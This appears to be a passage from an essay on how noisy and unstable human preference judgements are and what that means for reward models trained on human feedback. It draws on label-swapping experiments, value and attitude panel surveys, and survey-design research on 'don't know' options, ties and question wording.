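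### Assumptions that restore the ranking

The Bradley–Terry formula makes strong assumptions of this kind, but weaker ones can be enough. Suppose a person values A one point above B on 60 percent of occasions and three points below B on the rest. She chooses A 60 percent of the time, but on average she values B 0.6 points more. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) use this kind of lopsided noise to show that a majority of choices does not by itself reveal a preference. A majority does reveal the preference if the fluctuations are symmetric.

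They don't need to assume symmetry if the researcher also records how long each choice took. People tend to decide faster when they value two options very differently. In the example, the person would choose B quickly, because on those occasions they value B much more than A. The researchers' test amounts to applying every possible time limit to a person's answers. If the person chose A at least as often as B within every limit, then A's average value is at least as high as B's, whatever the shape of the noise. Participants in Boerstler's kidney study were slower on average when they went against their usual choice, as one would expect if the usual choice reflected a preference.

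The test relies on fast answers being a sign of strong preference, which isn't true of people who follow a cue. In the example about length, suppose the skimmers answer first. Out of 100 answers, the first 30 go 24 to 6 to the longer output. The other 70 go 42 to 28 to the shorter one, spread evenly over time. The longer output still leads at every time limit, so the test would identify it as the preferred output.

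Most AI datasets have only one answer per person. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) adapt the method to such data by measuring a group's average preference, which requires the further assumption that strength of preference is comparable between people. They first checked the method on questions with a known answer, such as which of two lines is longer, and then used it in a survey of the British public. For almost 40 percent of the questions, the raw percentages showed a significant difference between groups that the method contradicted. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suspect that in several of these cases people had given the socially acceptable answer. Repeating a question would not remove that bias, because people would probably give the same answer again.

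Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start from people who choose the same option however a researcher presents it. As a hypothetical example from AI feedback, suppose 70 percent of annotators choose A when it is on the left and 40 percent when it is on the right. If moving an option to the left leads some annotators to choose it and none to reject it, then 40 percent choose A in either position, 30 percent choose B in either position, and 30 percent choose whichever option is on the left. Among those who choose consistently, 57 percent prefer A. Among all annotators, the figure could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent, depending on what the position-followers would prefer if they judged the options themselves. Goldin and Reck argue that researchers have to learn how people's preferences are related to their susceptibility to framing before drawing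 conclusions about the whole population.

Offering a third option can also help. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) shows that, in its model of choice, a researcher can work out someone's full ranking of three options from how her chances of choosing each one change when all three are offered instead of two. The result holds only if people choose as the model describes, and the Bradley–Terry formula likewise depends on its own assumptions about how people choose.

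### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu took about 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons and swapped the chosen and rejected outputs in a random share of them. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels.

The average margin between the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs halved when about 16 percent of labels were wrong in the smaller model and about 33 percent in the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model puts in the labelled order, hardly changed at first. These are the falls for the smaller model:

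| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

This is roughly what the coin-toss example predicts. A coin toss gives the right answer half the time, so replacing 30 percent of labels with coin tosses has the same effect as swapping 15 percent of them. It shrinks a 2.20-point gap by 42 percent but doesn't change the order. Accuracy depends only on order, so it should stay fairly steady. Wu sees this as damage that standard tests miss, but it is also evidence that reward models can tolerate a lot of random error.

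However, the drop in accuracy understates how much the rankings changed. With 30 percent of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked about 20 percent of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, about 12 percent of pairs must have gone from matching the label to contradicting it, and about 8 percent from contradicting it to matching it.

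Wu also reversed labels selectively. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the score margin in both models, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The first result is a concern because people are least consistent about close pairs. However, Wu reversed all of these pairs, and people who were only guessing would still get about half of them right. It is also unclear why reversing the clearest judgements should do less harm, so the result needs repeating with errors more like those people make.

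Wu tested how the altered reward models would perform in use by having each one pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and at 50 percent there was no improvement. The result at 50 percent is unsurprising, since labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The altered models' own scores for their picks kept rising with the number of replies, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the replies were steadily improving.

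Wu judged the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels, not with people. The experiment therefore measures how far the altered models depart from another reward model, which may itself have faults. That model already scored longer replies somewhat higher (a correlation of .16). The correlation rose to .29 when 30 percent of labels were wrong, which suggests that a model may rely more on length as other information fades. Wu also reports .39 at 50 percent, but that is a different type of correlation, and the type used for the other two figures gives .15.

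### The case for current practice

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several objections to their own position, including that current methods already work well because individual errors average out over a large dataset. The coin-toss example supports this objection, as does a study by Shen, Sharma and Qin, cited by Wu, in which reward models tolerated random swaps of up to 30 or 40 percent of labels. A reward model also learns from many similar comparisons, so it can learn that people prefer correct answers even if each comparison has only one, slightly unreliable, label. This defence is convincing for outputs that differ clearly in quality.

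It doesn't cover errors that lean in one direction, and for those, defenders can turn to richer noise models. A developer who knows that 30 percent of answers are coin tosses can undo their effect:

(0.78 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 0.90

The same works for the habit of picking longer outputs. If she knows how common the habit is and how strong, she can subtract its contribution and recover the true preference:

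(0.48 − 0.06) / 0.7 = 0.60

But if she mistakes the habit for coin-tossing, she gets (0.48 − 0.15) / 0.7, or 0.47, which is further from the truth than the raw figure. Wu lists several noise-correcting methods, including one from 2026 that allows the risk of a wrong label to vary between comparisons. Wu objects that they all assume the developer can identify the pattern of errors. The objection is fair for existing datasets, but a developer who collects new data could learn the pattern by repeating some questions and varying the cues.

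People may prefer longer answers partly because they contain more useful information, so adding a term that removes the whole effect of length would also remove the preference for that information.

AI models trained on human feedback turn out to be useful, which is good evidence that the feedback contains a lot of real information. It is weaker evidence that the feedback is free of any particular bias, because developers often judge finished models by asking people to compare outputs. If those people also favour longer answers, a model that has learned to be long-winded will do well in the test. Large errors can also go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of ratings, that someone found by reading through the data months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

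### Would it help to drop inconsistent annotators?

One obvious way to deal with inconsistent answers is to remove the people who give them or give their answers less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues report changed harm verdicts, but the new verdicts could be better or worse, so they do not show that this improves a reward model.

Keswani and colleagues found that predictions were wrong more often for people whose answers were unstable, but this does not show that leaving those people out would improve predictions for anyone else. A system that learned only from people with stable answers might also represent the others badly.

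In the coin-toss example, filtering out all the guessers would restore the 90 percent share, and the 70 answers remaining from every 100 would be more useful than the original 100.

Dropping inconsistent annotators could make the data worse if some annotators habitually choose the longer output. Suppose the longer of two outputs is the worse one. Of 100 annotators, 70 judge quality and choose the better output 60 percent of the time, while the other 30 choose the longer one 80 percent of the time. If the developer asks everyone twice, the first group will repeat their answer 52 percent of the time and the second group 68 percent. If she measures each person's consistency accurately and drops the 35 least consistent people, all of them will come from the first group, and the better output's share of the choices will fall from 48 to about 42 percent.

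Real annotators will include both guessers and people who follow cues, so the effect of filtering depends on how many there are of each. Researchers could test this effect by training one reward model without the inconsistent annotators and another without an equal number of randomly chosen ones. People would then need to judge the results under conditions that reduce the influence of length and position. Otherwise, the comparison might favour whichever model had picked up the judges' own biases.

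## Do value surveys find something steadier?

A developer who distrusts people's verdicts on particular outputs could try to learn their values instead. In psychology, values are abstract ideals, such as security, freedom or caring for others, that guide what a person wants in many situations. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) describes the usual view that values, unlike attitudes, do not easily change with circumstances. If so, an AI system could learn someone's values once and use them to work out what that person would want in new cases.

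### Values over twelve years

The most widely used list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and includes benevolence, security, achievement and power. In one of his questionnaires, respondents read descriptions of imaginary people, such as a woman who considers success very important, and say how similar they are to each one.

Leijen and colleagues followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and measured nine of these values seven times. Scores on the same value had an average correlation of .53 between consecutive rounds, which were one to three years apart. Between the first and last rounds, the average was .44, ranging from .38 for power to .48 for self-direction. These figures are surprisingly low compared with the Dutch scale of views on immigration described earlier, which correlated at .72 over nine years.

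Much of the shortfall is probably measurement error, because the correlation fell only from .53 to .44 as the interval grew from about two years to twelve. If values change at a constant rate, those figures imply a reliability of about .55 and a true stability of about .80 over twelve years. The same calculation gives .84 over nine years, compared with roughly .90 for attitudes toward immigration. This rough estimate suggests that values are fairly steady, but no steadier than well-measured attitudes toward one political issue.

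Other studies give very different figures. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) cites an Australian study in which correlations over two years ranged from .26 for power to .58 for self-direction. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) reports average correlations of .69 and then .77 over successive four-year gaps among 270 people in their twenties. Young people's values are usually less stable, so age cannot explain these higher figures. In the Dutch panel, the twelve-year correlation was .34 for Millennials and .47 for Baby Boomers. Differences between the questionnaires may partly explain the variation between studies.

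Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with the same person's ranking in 2020. The average correlation was .61, but Dutch people in general put benevolence and security near the top and stimulation near the bottom, so two strangers' rankings would also be similar. Comparing pairs of strangers would show how much of the .61 comes from these shared priorities.

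The correlation can also be high when everyone's values change in the same way. If every person in a survey came to value tradition one point more, their ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. Smallenbroek and colleagues looked for such shifts in two German panels lasting 18 and 26 years, and found that people's values kept changing until about age 40. Concern for others and for social order rose with age, while the desire for success and power fell. A record of someone's values at 25 could therefore be out of date at 40, even if she still ranked the same among people her age.

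### General principles and particular cases

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people about general moral principles and scores them on harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) lists two studies in which the same people took it twice. The correlations between first and second scores ranged from .68 to .82 in one study and from .46 to .75 in the other.

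To compare these figures with judgements about particular cases, the researchers asked 288 people, mostly in Britain, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas, and asked again about a week later. The two sets of ratings correlated at .66 on average, and 14 percent of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other. So the general principles were not clearly steadier than the judgements about cases, even though each foundation score combines several answers and each dilemma was a single question. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared the two kinds of judgement directly and found that they were similarly stable on three measures.

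Few people seem to have changed their verdicts because they had thought again. People who said that reflection or discussion had changed their minds accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked about the dilemmas a third time, people who had already changed a judgement were more likely than others to change it.

A dispute over a study of Australian twins shows how a poor questionnaire can make values look unstable. Smith, Alford and colleagues, in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, found that people's moral foundations varied substantially over time. Haidt, who helped develop moral foundations theory, replied in *Are moral foundations heritable?* that their first round had used only two questions per foundation. He checked those questions in his own data from 28,596 people and estimated their average reliability at .53, compared with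 .71 for the four-question version used in the second round. If he is right, people's scores in the two rounds would correlate at only about .61 (the square root of .53 × .71) even if their values had not changed at all. Smith and colleagues had reported better reliability, which Haidt attributes to people's habit of rating everything high or low. His objection greatly weakens their evidence of instability, but it does not show that the values were stable.

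### Do people update or return to a settled view?

Someone who gives a new answer may have changed her mind for good, or she may soon return to a settled view. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested which is more common in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. They used 183 questions about attitudes, beliefs and habits from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of Americans three times each over four years.

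In their "active updating" model, a person starts from her last answer and adjusts it, so any change carries forward. In their "settled dispositions" model, she has a fixed baseline and each answer departs from it temporarily. As with Converse's interviews, the third answer separates the two: the first answer should predict it as well as the second does if people are settled, and should add nothing if they update. The researchers combined the two possibilities in one equation:

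predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The weight φ is .5 if people are settled and moves towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common.

One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all of them had settled views and had answered out of character in one of those interviews, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference, 18 people, as their estimate of lasting change. That is a little low, because everyone who had really changed their mind would keep the new answer, not just half of them. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 split evenly,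 37 + 110 would have kept the new answer, which matches the observed 147. Even 37 is less than 2 percent of the sample, and this question showed more updating than three-quarters of the others.

There was no evidence of updating for 75 of the 183 questions, and φ was not far above .5 for most of the rest. A second analysis, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), used a different statistical method and treated each group of respondents separately, which gave 536 cases. The settled model fitted better in 71 percent of them and the updating model in 16 percent, with the rest unclear. Only the questions about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home showed updating in every group.

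Someone who answers by tossing a coin at every interview also fits the settled model, because none of her changes last. The 71 percent is therefore not the share of questions on which people have firm views. Measurement error also pushes φ towards .5, and the constant α absorbs any shift that affects everyone equally. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* uses 544 questions from ten panels to examine whether settled answers are durable opinions or temporary ones put together from stored considerations.

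The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed updating in years when leading politicians were changing their own positions. On some subjects, including whether most people can be trusted, only respondents aged 30 or under updated. Studies of longer panels also report more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence that attitudes and values shift after major life transitions. This is compatible with finding less change in shorter panels, since small changes add up. If 1 percent of people changed their view for good every two years, about 14 percent would have done so after thirty years.

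### When the same question means different things

Even if everyone in a survey has settled values and reports them consistently, comparing two groups requires measurement invariance, which means that a question relates to the underlying value in the same way in both groups.

In a hypothetical survey, researchers ask people in two countries how strongly they agree, from 0 to 10, that children should obey their parents. They want to measure respect for authority, which in this example also runs from 0 to 10. In the second country's language, the word for "obey" suggests fear, so people there answer two points lower than equally respectful people in the first country.

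| | How respect becomes an answer | True average respect | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 2 + 0.8 × respect | 5 | 6.0 |
| Second country | 0.8 × respect | 6 | 4.8 |

The second country respects authority more but appears to respect it less. Interviewing the same people again would not reveal the mistake, because everyone would give the same answer as before.

Researchers check for this problem by asking several questions about each value. They test whether the questions measure the same value in every group, then whether a stronger value changes the answers by the same amount (the 0.8 in the table), and finally whether people who hold the value equally strongly give the same answer on average (the 2 and the missing 2). Group averages can be compared only if all three hold. With a single question, as in the table, nobody could tell a difference in language from a difference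 in respect.

The World Values Survey, run in about a hundred countries since 1981, has had trouble with these checks. In 2016 the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested its best-known scales, which place countries on broad dimensions such as religious against secular values, and found that they did not work the same way across the full range of countries. Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who had developed the scales, replied that a country's average score still predicts what it should, such as how democratic the country is. That is a reasonable defence of using the scales to compare countries, but it is less helpful for working out what one person meant by her answer.

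The same problem can arise between two annotators. One may take "helpful" to mean "informative", as in the earlier example from Ghafouri and colleagues, while the other takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Suppose they read three replies to a man who has lost his job, and agree completely about what each reply offers:

| Reply | Informative | Supportive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 9 |
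| C | 7 | 7 |

The first annotator takes "more helpful" to mean more informative and ranks the replies A, C, B, while the second takes it to mean more supportive and ranks them B, C, A. Each would repeat their ranking next month. But every pair of replies gets one vote each way, so a reward model using the Bradley–Terry formula would score all three equally, as it would on average if both annotators had chosen at random.

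Asking the annotators twice would rule out coin-flipping but would not explain why they disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the remedy depends on the reason for the disagreement. If the annotators want different things, a developer might personalise the model, but if they only interpret the word differently, she should rewrite the question. She could find out by asking which reply they think the man should receive. If both name A, they disagreed only about what the word means.

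### What AI projects ask the public

Some AI researchers use value surveys to test language models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic built a test called GlobalOpinionQA from questions in the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. It compares a model's answers with the spread of answers in each country. Developers could also train a model to match that spread.

People's unstable answers do less harm in a value survey than in a reward model, because a country's totals can hold steady while individuals change their answers, as Converse found in the 1950s. But the totals still depend on how the question is worded, and they can mix real opinions with guesses. Each round of the World Values Survey generally interviews new people, so researchers can't use it to separate opinions from guesses by checking whether the same person repeats an answer.

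Other projects let people use their own words. The 1,500 participants in PRISM rated replies and also wrote two to five sentences on how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these written responses into categories of value. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49 percent. No other value reached 25 percent, with politeness and usefulness at 22 percent each.

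Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that different people want different things, but these percentages are weak evidence for that, because someone who doesn't mention politeness may still want it. The answers, which they describe as "top of mind", averaged 40 words. On the considerations model, the 49 percent are the people who thought of truth while writing. PRISM asked each person once, so we don't know how many would mention truth again.

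The explicit disagreements are better evidence. Fifteen percent of people commented on whether AI should seem human. Of those, 57 percent were in favour, 33 percent were against and the rest had mixed feelings. Among people who raised safety guardrails, 65 percent were in favour and 23 percent were against.

People who asked for truth also described it in different ways. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of a question so they could decide for themselves, and others wanted facts even if unpopular. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale doubt that a single reward model can satisfy them all. However, most people who asked for truth just used words such as "factual" or "accurate", and the survey did not ask what they meant. Someone who asked for expert sources might also have been happy to see several sides.

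The researchers had a similar difficulty with their own categories. One coded all the answers and another independently coded a tenth of them. Their agreement was .49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute the disagreement to "divergent but stable interpretations" of some labels, including the one for helpfulness, friendship and love. To confirm that the interpretations were stable, each coder would have to sort the same answers again.

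Public input can also go directly into the written principles that guide a model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on a constitution based on the results. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other step towards public participation in such a constitution, and they object that this one included only people in the United States. A single round of voting also cannot show whether people would vote the same way a month later, or whether those who voted for a rule would approve of the replies a model gives when it follows that rule.

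People can agree on a principle but ask for different things under it, as happened in the Global AI Dialogues, a later consultation in several countries. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, participants broadly agreed that AI should be accessible. For education, Nigerians took this to mean good-quality output, while Germans and Japanese took it to mean teaching adapted to the individual.

### Opinions about AI itself

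In December 2022, 38 percent of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By August 2023 the figure was 52 percent. ChatGPT was released just before the first poll, and people may have changed their minds as they learned about it, though the meaning of "AI" had probably changed as well.

Kiley and Vaisey found the same problem in a question about confidence in the people running the executive branch of the US government, which showed more updating than any other question they tested. In the group for which the president changed between the first two interviews, φ was .95, but in the group interviewed entirely under President Obama it was .57. Many people had given a new answer because the question was now about someone else. Opinions about AI could likewise change each time the products improve, even if people's standards stay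 the same.

The wording of PRISM's question may have affected these opinions. It gave "professional assistance vs. storytelling" as an example of where people might want an AI to behave differently, and many respondents then distinguished between professional settings and casual or storytelling ones. Some may have held this view already, but everyone saw the same example, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have drawn the distinction without it.

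PRISM's question also asked for at least two sentences and didn't suggest "I have no view" as an answer. In the older surveys of political opinion, many more people chose such an option when the question mentioned it. The effect could be larger for AI, because the subject is newer and people have had less time to learn which positions go with which party. It could also be smaller, since many people now use chatbots and know what annoys them. Measuring the effect would require a split sample, in which half get PRISM's question and the other half are first asked whether they have thought about how an AI should behave.

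### What broad values leave open

Broad questions produced steadier answers in one part of the General Social Survey. People answered more consistently when asked whether they were liberal or conservative, or how much the government should do, than when asked how much it should spend on particular things. But they were also consistent about abortion and legalising marijuana, which are specific but familiar issues, so familiarity seems to matter at least as much as breadth.

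Even a steady value may predict decisions poorly. In Haidt's data, people's moral foundation scores correlated with their self-described politics at about .45 on average, so a typical score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in their politics. A single choice between two replies is likely to be harder to predict than political outlook, which is a general trait.

Values that nearly everyone shares are the least useful for settling disputes. In PRISM, 729 people asked for truthfulness and nobody asked for the opposite, so a developer can safely write truthfulness into a constitution. The developer would still have to specify what the model should do when experts disagree, or when a user asks for an unpopular opinion.

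One PRISM participant said they asked an AI model to play a transphobic parent so they could practise coming out, and it refused. Someone who supports strict guardrails might defend the refusal because the role-play would produce hateful speech. Both could give the same answer every year to a survey question about whether AI should protect people from harm.

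## Which ways of asking give more stable answers?

A developer who still needs people's judgements on particular replies can change how she asks for them. Some changes make the answers more stable, while others only show which answers are unstable. More stable answers are not always closer to what people want.

### Asking again

The simplest way to check whether an annotator's preference is stable is to show her the same two outputs on another day. This shows how far a developer can rely on her first answer, but it doesn't make her preference more stable.

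For one person and one pair, the check needs a lot of answers. Suppose the developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real preference, and at most a 5 percent chance of mistaking coin-tossing for one. If the answers are independent, she needs roughly this many:

| How often the annotator chooses the output she prefers | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 12 |
| 80 percent | 20 |
| 70 percent | 50 |
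| 60 percent | 200 |

Anyone asked to compare the same two poems 200 times would remember their earlier answers, so the answers wouldn't be independent. In practice, this means a developer can't tell whether one person has a weak preference between two particular options or no preference at all.

A researcher collecting preference judgments can learn more by spreading the repeated questions across many annotators. If 1,000 annotators judge 100 pairs each and see ten of them a second time, she pays for 10 percent more answers and gets 10,000 repeats. That is enough to compare how often people reverse themselves on factual questions and on questions about harm, which helps her decide which kind needs more answers or a better screen. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that full testing would be expensive but think even a small set of repeats would help, though they don't know how small it could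 be.

They also recommend rewording items. In their own small survey, about 13 percent of annotators gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only in minor wording. But it can be hard to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing, as their reactor prompts showed.

### Letting people say they don't know

The older experiments found that many people choose "don't know" when a question offers it. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, repeated the test online with 4,810 Americans and eight political issues. Half the respondents could choose "support", "oppose" or "don't know", and the other half could choose only "support" or "oppose". Everyone could skip a question.

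A skip link is a poor substitute for a visible "don't know" button. People without the button skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions. People with the button declined to answer 15 percent of the time, and 38.5 percent of them chose "don't know" on the estate tax.

The option changed the overall balance of opinion by only about one percentage point on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was larger among people who correctly answered at most one of five factual questions about politics. They split almost evenly over keeping the estate tax when the option was absent, but when it was offered, only 39 percent of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax.

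Elkjær and Wlezien attribute the change to people with no opinion guessing at random when they have to answer, which pulls the result towards 50–50. But random guessing alone would produce a change this large only if about nine in ten of these people were guessing. Some who chose "don't know" probably leaned towards keeping the tax, although the estimate is so imprecise that chance could account for much of the gap.

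People who answered even though they could decline were also more confident in their answers, especially on the estate tax, as we would expect if unsure people dropped out. But nobody asked them again, so this doesn't show that their answers would be the same a month later.

The main drawback of offering a "no opinion" option is that it also removes people who have views. In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002), Krosnick and his co-authors analysed nine experiments from three household surveys and found that people with the least education were most likely to choose it. According to Elkjær and Wlezien, many survey organisations left the option out because of that paper, which suggested that it discouraged people from working out their opinions without improving the remaining answers.

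*Scale-Sensitive Response Behavior* lists five reasons besides ignorance for choosing "don't know". A person may be torn or neutral, may not understand the question or the scale, or may want to save effort. Separate buttons for "about equally good", "I can't decide" and "I don't understand this topic" would distinguish some of these.

Annotators may rarely use such buttons, and fewer than three percent did in the experiment. But Eckman and colleagues also cite a study in which annotators could mark a label as uncertain. They did so more often for some types of text, and the trained model struggled with those types too. So even when a label is kept in the dataset, noting that the annotator was unsure can make it more useful.

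### Ties and degrees of preference

According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), developers rarely let people say they are indifferent between two outputs, because that answer seems to contain no useful information. Public sites for comparing chatbots do allow it. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that 30–40 percent of comparisons in three datasets ended in a draw.

Systems that rank chatbots usually treat a draw as evidence that the two are equally good. In one study, ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results by 1–3 percent. Draws were about a third more common on very easy or highly objective questions. If two chatbots both name the capital of France correctly, a draw is the right verdict on those answers but weak evidence about which chatbot is better. A reward model could still learn from that draw because it scores particular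 outputs.

A draw can also mean that both replies are terrible. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human judgements, therefore include a separate option, "neither response is valid", for pairs where choosing a winner would be pointless.

Asking how strongly people prefer an output should help if strong preferences are more stable, as the small three-day retest of ChatGPT replies suggested. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a related idea on HelpSteer3 by checking whether one annotator agreed with the others when the others all preferred the same reply. Agreement was more likely when the others had expressed strong preferences, but only by 3.65 percentage points.

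Developers have tried training on these answers. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. If people rated one reply 5 and the other 2, for example, the margin could be 3. The reward model then had to score the preferred reply more than 3 points higher for the formula to give the recorded choice a probability above 50%. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the benefit had diminished.

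*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of preference strengths. It trains a reward model to give wider score gaps to stronger preferences. Because people use words like "clear" and "slight" differently, it compares these ratings only within each annotator. Training on the ratings raised the model's score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Measuring strength by agreement among four annotators instead raised it by 3.0 points.

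Agreement seems to be the better signal, but it requires several people to judge each pair, and it doesn't measure how firmly each person holds a preference. If half of the annotators firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the method will treat the pair as a weak preference. Response times did not help either, perhaps because they included the time annotators spent giving reasons and other ratings.

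Some researchers keep only the strong preferences, which in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left 35 percent of the usable judgements. These judgements should be more stable, but a model trained on them learns little about close calls, where a developer most needs to know what people would choose.

### Clearer questions, and more of them

Averaging the answers to several questions gives a more stable score, but only for what the questions have in common. Asking about several qualities separately can also help because people consider each one. In an experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, some annotators checked tweets for both hate speech and offensive language on a single screen, while others answered about each on its own screen. The second group reported more of both, and models trained on their labels performed better. Some of the increase may come from people's tendency to say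 yes, which separate yes/no questions can encourage.

Krosnick reports that rating scales are more reliable and valid when every point has a verbal label, not just the two ends. PRISM's slider had labels only at the ends, so two people could easily mean different things by a score near 70. The choice of numbers can also mislead people, who may interpret a scale from 0 to 10 as running from none to a lot, and one from −5 to +5 as running from bad to good.

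Explaining the question helps as well. Survey interviewers traditionally refused to explain questions and told confused respondents that a question "means whatever it means to you". When researchers let interviewers clarify questions, people's reports became substantially more valid. Eckman and colleagues recommend putting definitions in the question itself, because people rarely click on links to them. They also recommend testing the wording on a small group first. Examples need care, since annotators may look only for cases that resemble them.

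A definition can also settle the issue that the developer wanted people to judge. If the instructions define "helpful" as "informative", annotators will agree more often, but their answers will no longer show how much they value emotional support. Such a definition is reasonable if the developer wants to know which reply is more informative, but it is a mistake to then describe the result as what people prefer.

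### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm assumes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues go further and train people to choose the way a learning algorithm expects. Their participants watched pairs of short clips from a game in which a vehicle drives across a grid. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. Everyone learned these values before choosing between clips.

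An algorithm can interpret such choices in at least two ways. It can assume that people prefer the clip with the higher point total, called its partial return, or the clip with less regret, meaning that its moves fall less short of the best possible play. If one vehicle collects a coin while driving away from the goal and another drives straight towards the goal without reaching it, the first clip has the higher partial return and the second has less regret.

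The researchers tried to influence people's choices in three ways:

| What they changed | People per group | Did choices move towards the intended rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen | 39–43 | Yes, for both rules |
| Taught people to calculate one of them, with practice | 10 | Yes, for both rules |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly; clear only for partial return |

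In the study that changed only the wording, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a follow-up with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, a question written to encourage one rule significantly moved choices towards a different one. Small changes in wording can therefore influence answers in ways the designer did not intend.

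They also taught people in one game and tested them in another. Lessons about partial return carried over, but lessons about regret did not change people's choices, perhaps because the calculations had tired them. The groups were small, and the statistical tests compared individual choices rather than people, so the results are less certain than they appear.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences. That is plausible in the game, because the researchers had given everyone the same point values and could check whether an algorithm recovered them. The algorithm usually came closer to those values when it used choices the researchers had influenced, although teaching people to follow partial return made the result worse in the original game.

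An annotator who compares two replies to a grieving user has no list of points for scoring them. If a developer teaches her to count facts, her choices will become easier to predict whether or not she cares about facts, so a better fit to the algorithm is no evidence that her preferences are being measured better. A fairer test would be whether her trained answers predict something outside the training, such as which reply she would choose for herself a month later. The game studies tested neither this nor whether people's choices were stable over time.

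Changing the algorithm may be the better option. In the second game, untrained people followed regret more closely than people trained in partial return followed partial return. Yet most algorithms of this kind assume partial return. The two rules differ less for a chatbot that gives a single reply, so the choice between them matters mainly for longer tasks.

People also adjust their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach an AI system a norm when they believed their answers would train it. Telling annotators what their answers are for may therefore change the answers.

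### Discussing the question first

Deliberation gives people time, information and other people's arguments before they answer. In a 2019 experiment called America in One Room, more than 500 randomly selected American voters spent a weekend discussing five national issues. A control group answered the same questions without attending. Participants' views on many proposals changed more than the control group's, and about a year later the two groups still differed in how they intended to vote.

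The control group makes it unlikely that the news caused these differences. But participants had also read briefing papers and questioned experts, so the discussion may not have been the cause. A lasting difference between groups also doesn't show that each person's answers became steadier. To test that, researchers would have to question both groups twice after the event and compare how often people contradicted themselves.

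More thought may not always help. In Zaller and Feldman's 1987 survey, talking about an issue before answering did not make people's answers more stable. Discussion can also change a view instead of uncovering it. A developer may want this when people are writing general rules for an AI system, because a considered opinion seems a better basis for a rule than a first reaction. But a weekend of discussion is far too expensive to use for comparing thousands of pairs of replies.

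Wu suggests, but did not test, a cheaper version for AI feedback in which annotators state their criteria before choosing. A test could randomly assign some annotators to state their criteria first, then show everyone the same pairs again a week later.

### Asking for reasons

A written reason can reveal that someone misread a reply or judged it by the wrong standard. Researchers test survey questions in a similar way, by asking people to think aloud as they answer. Krosnick reports that this readily reveals confusion, although separate rounds of testing often find different problems.

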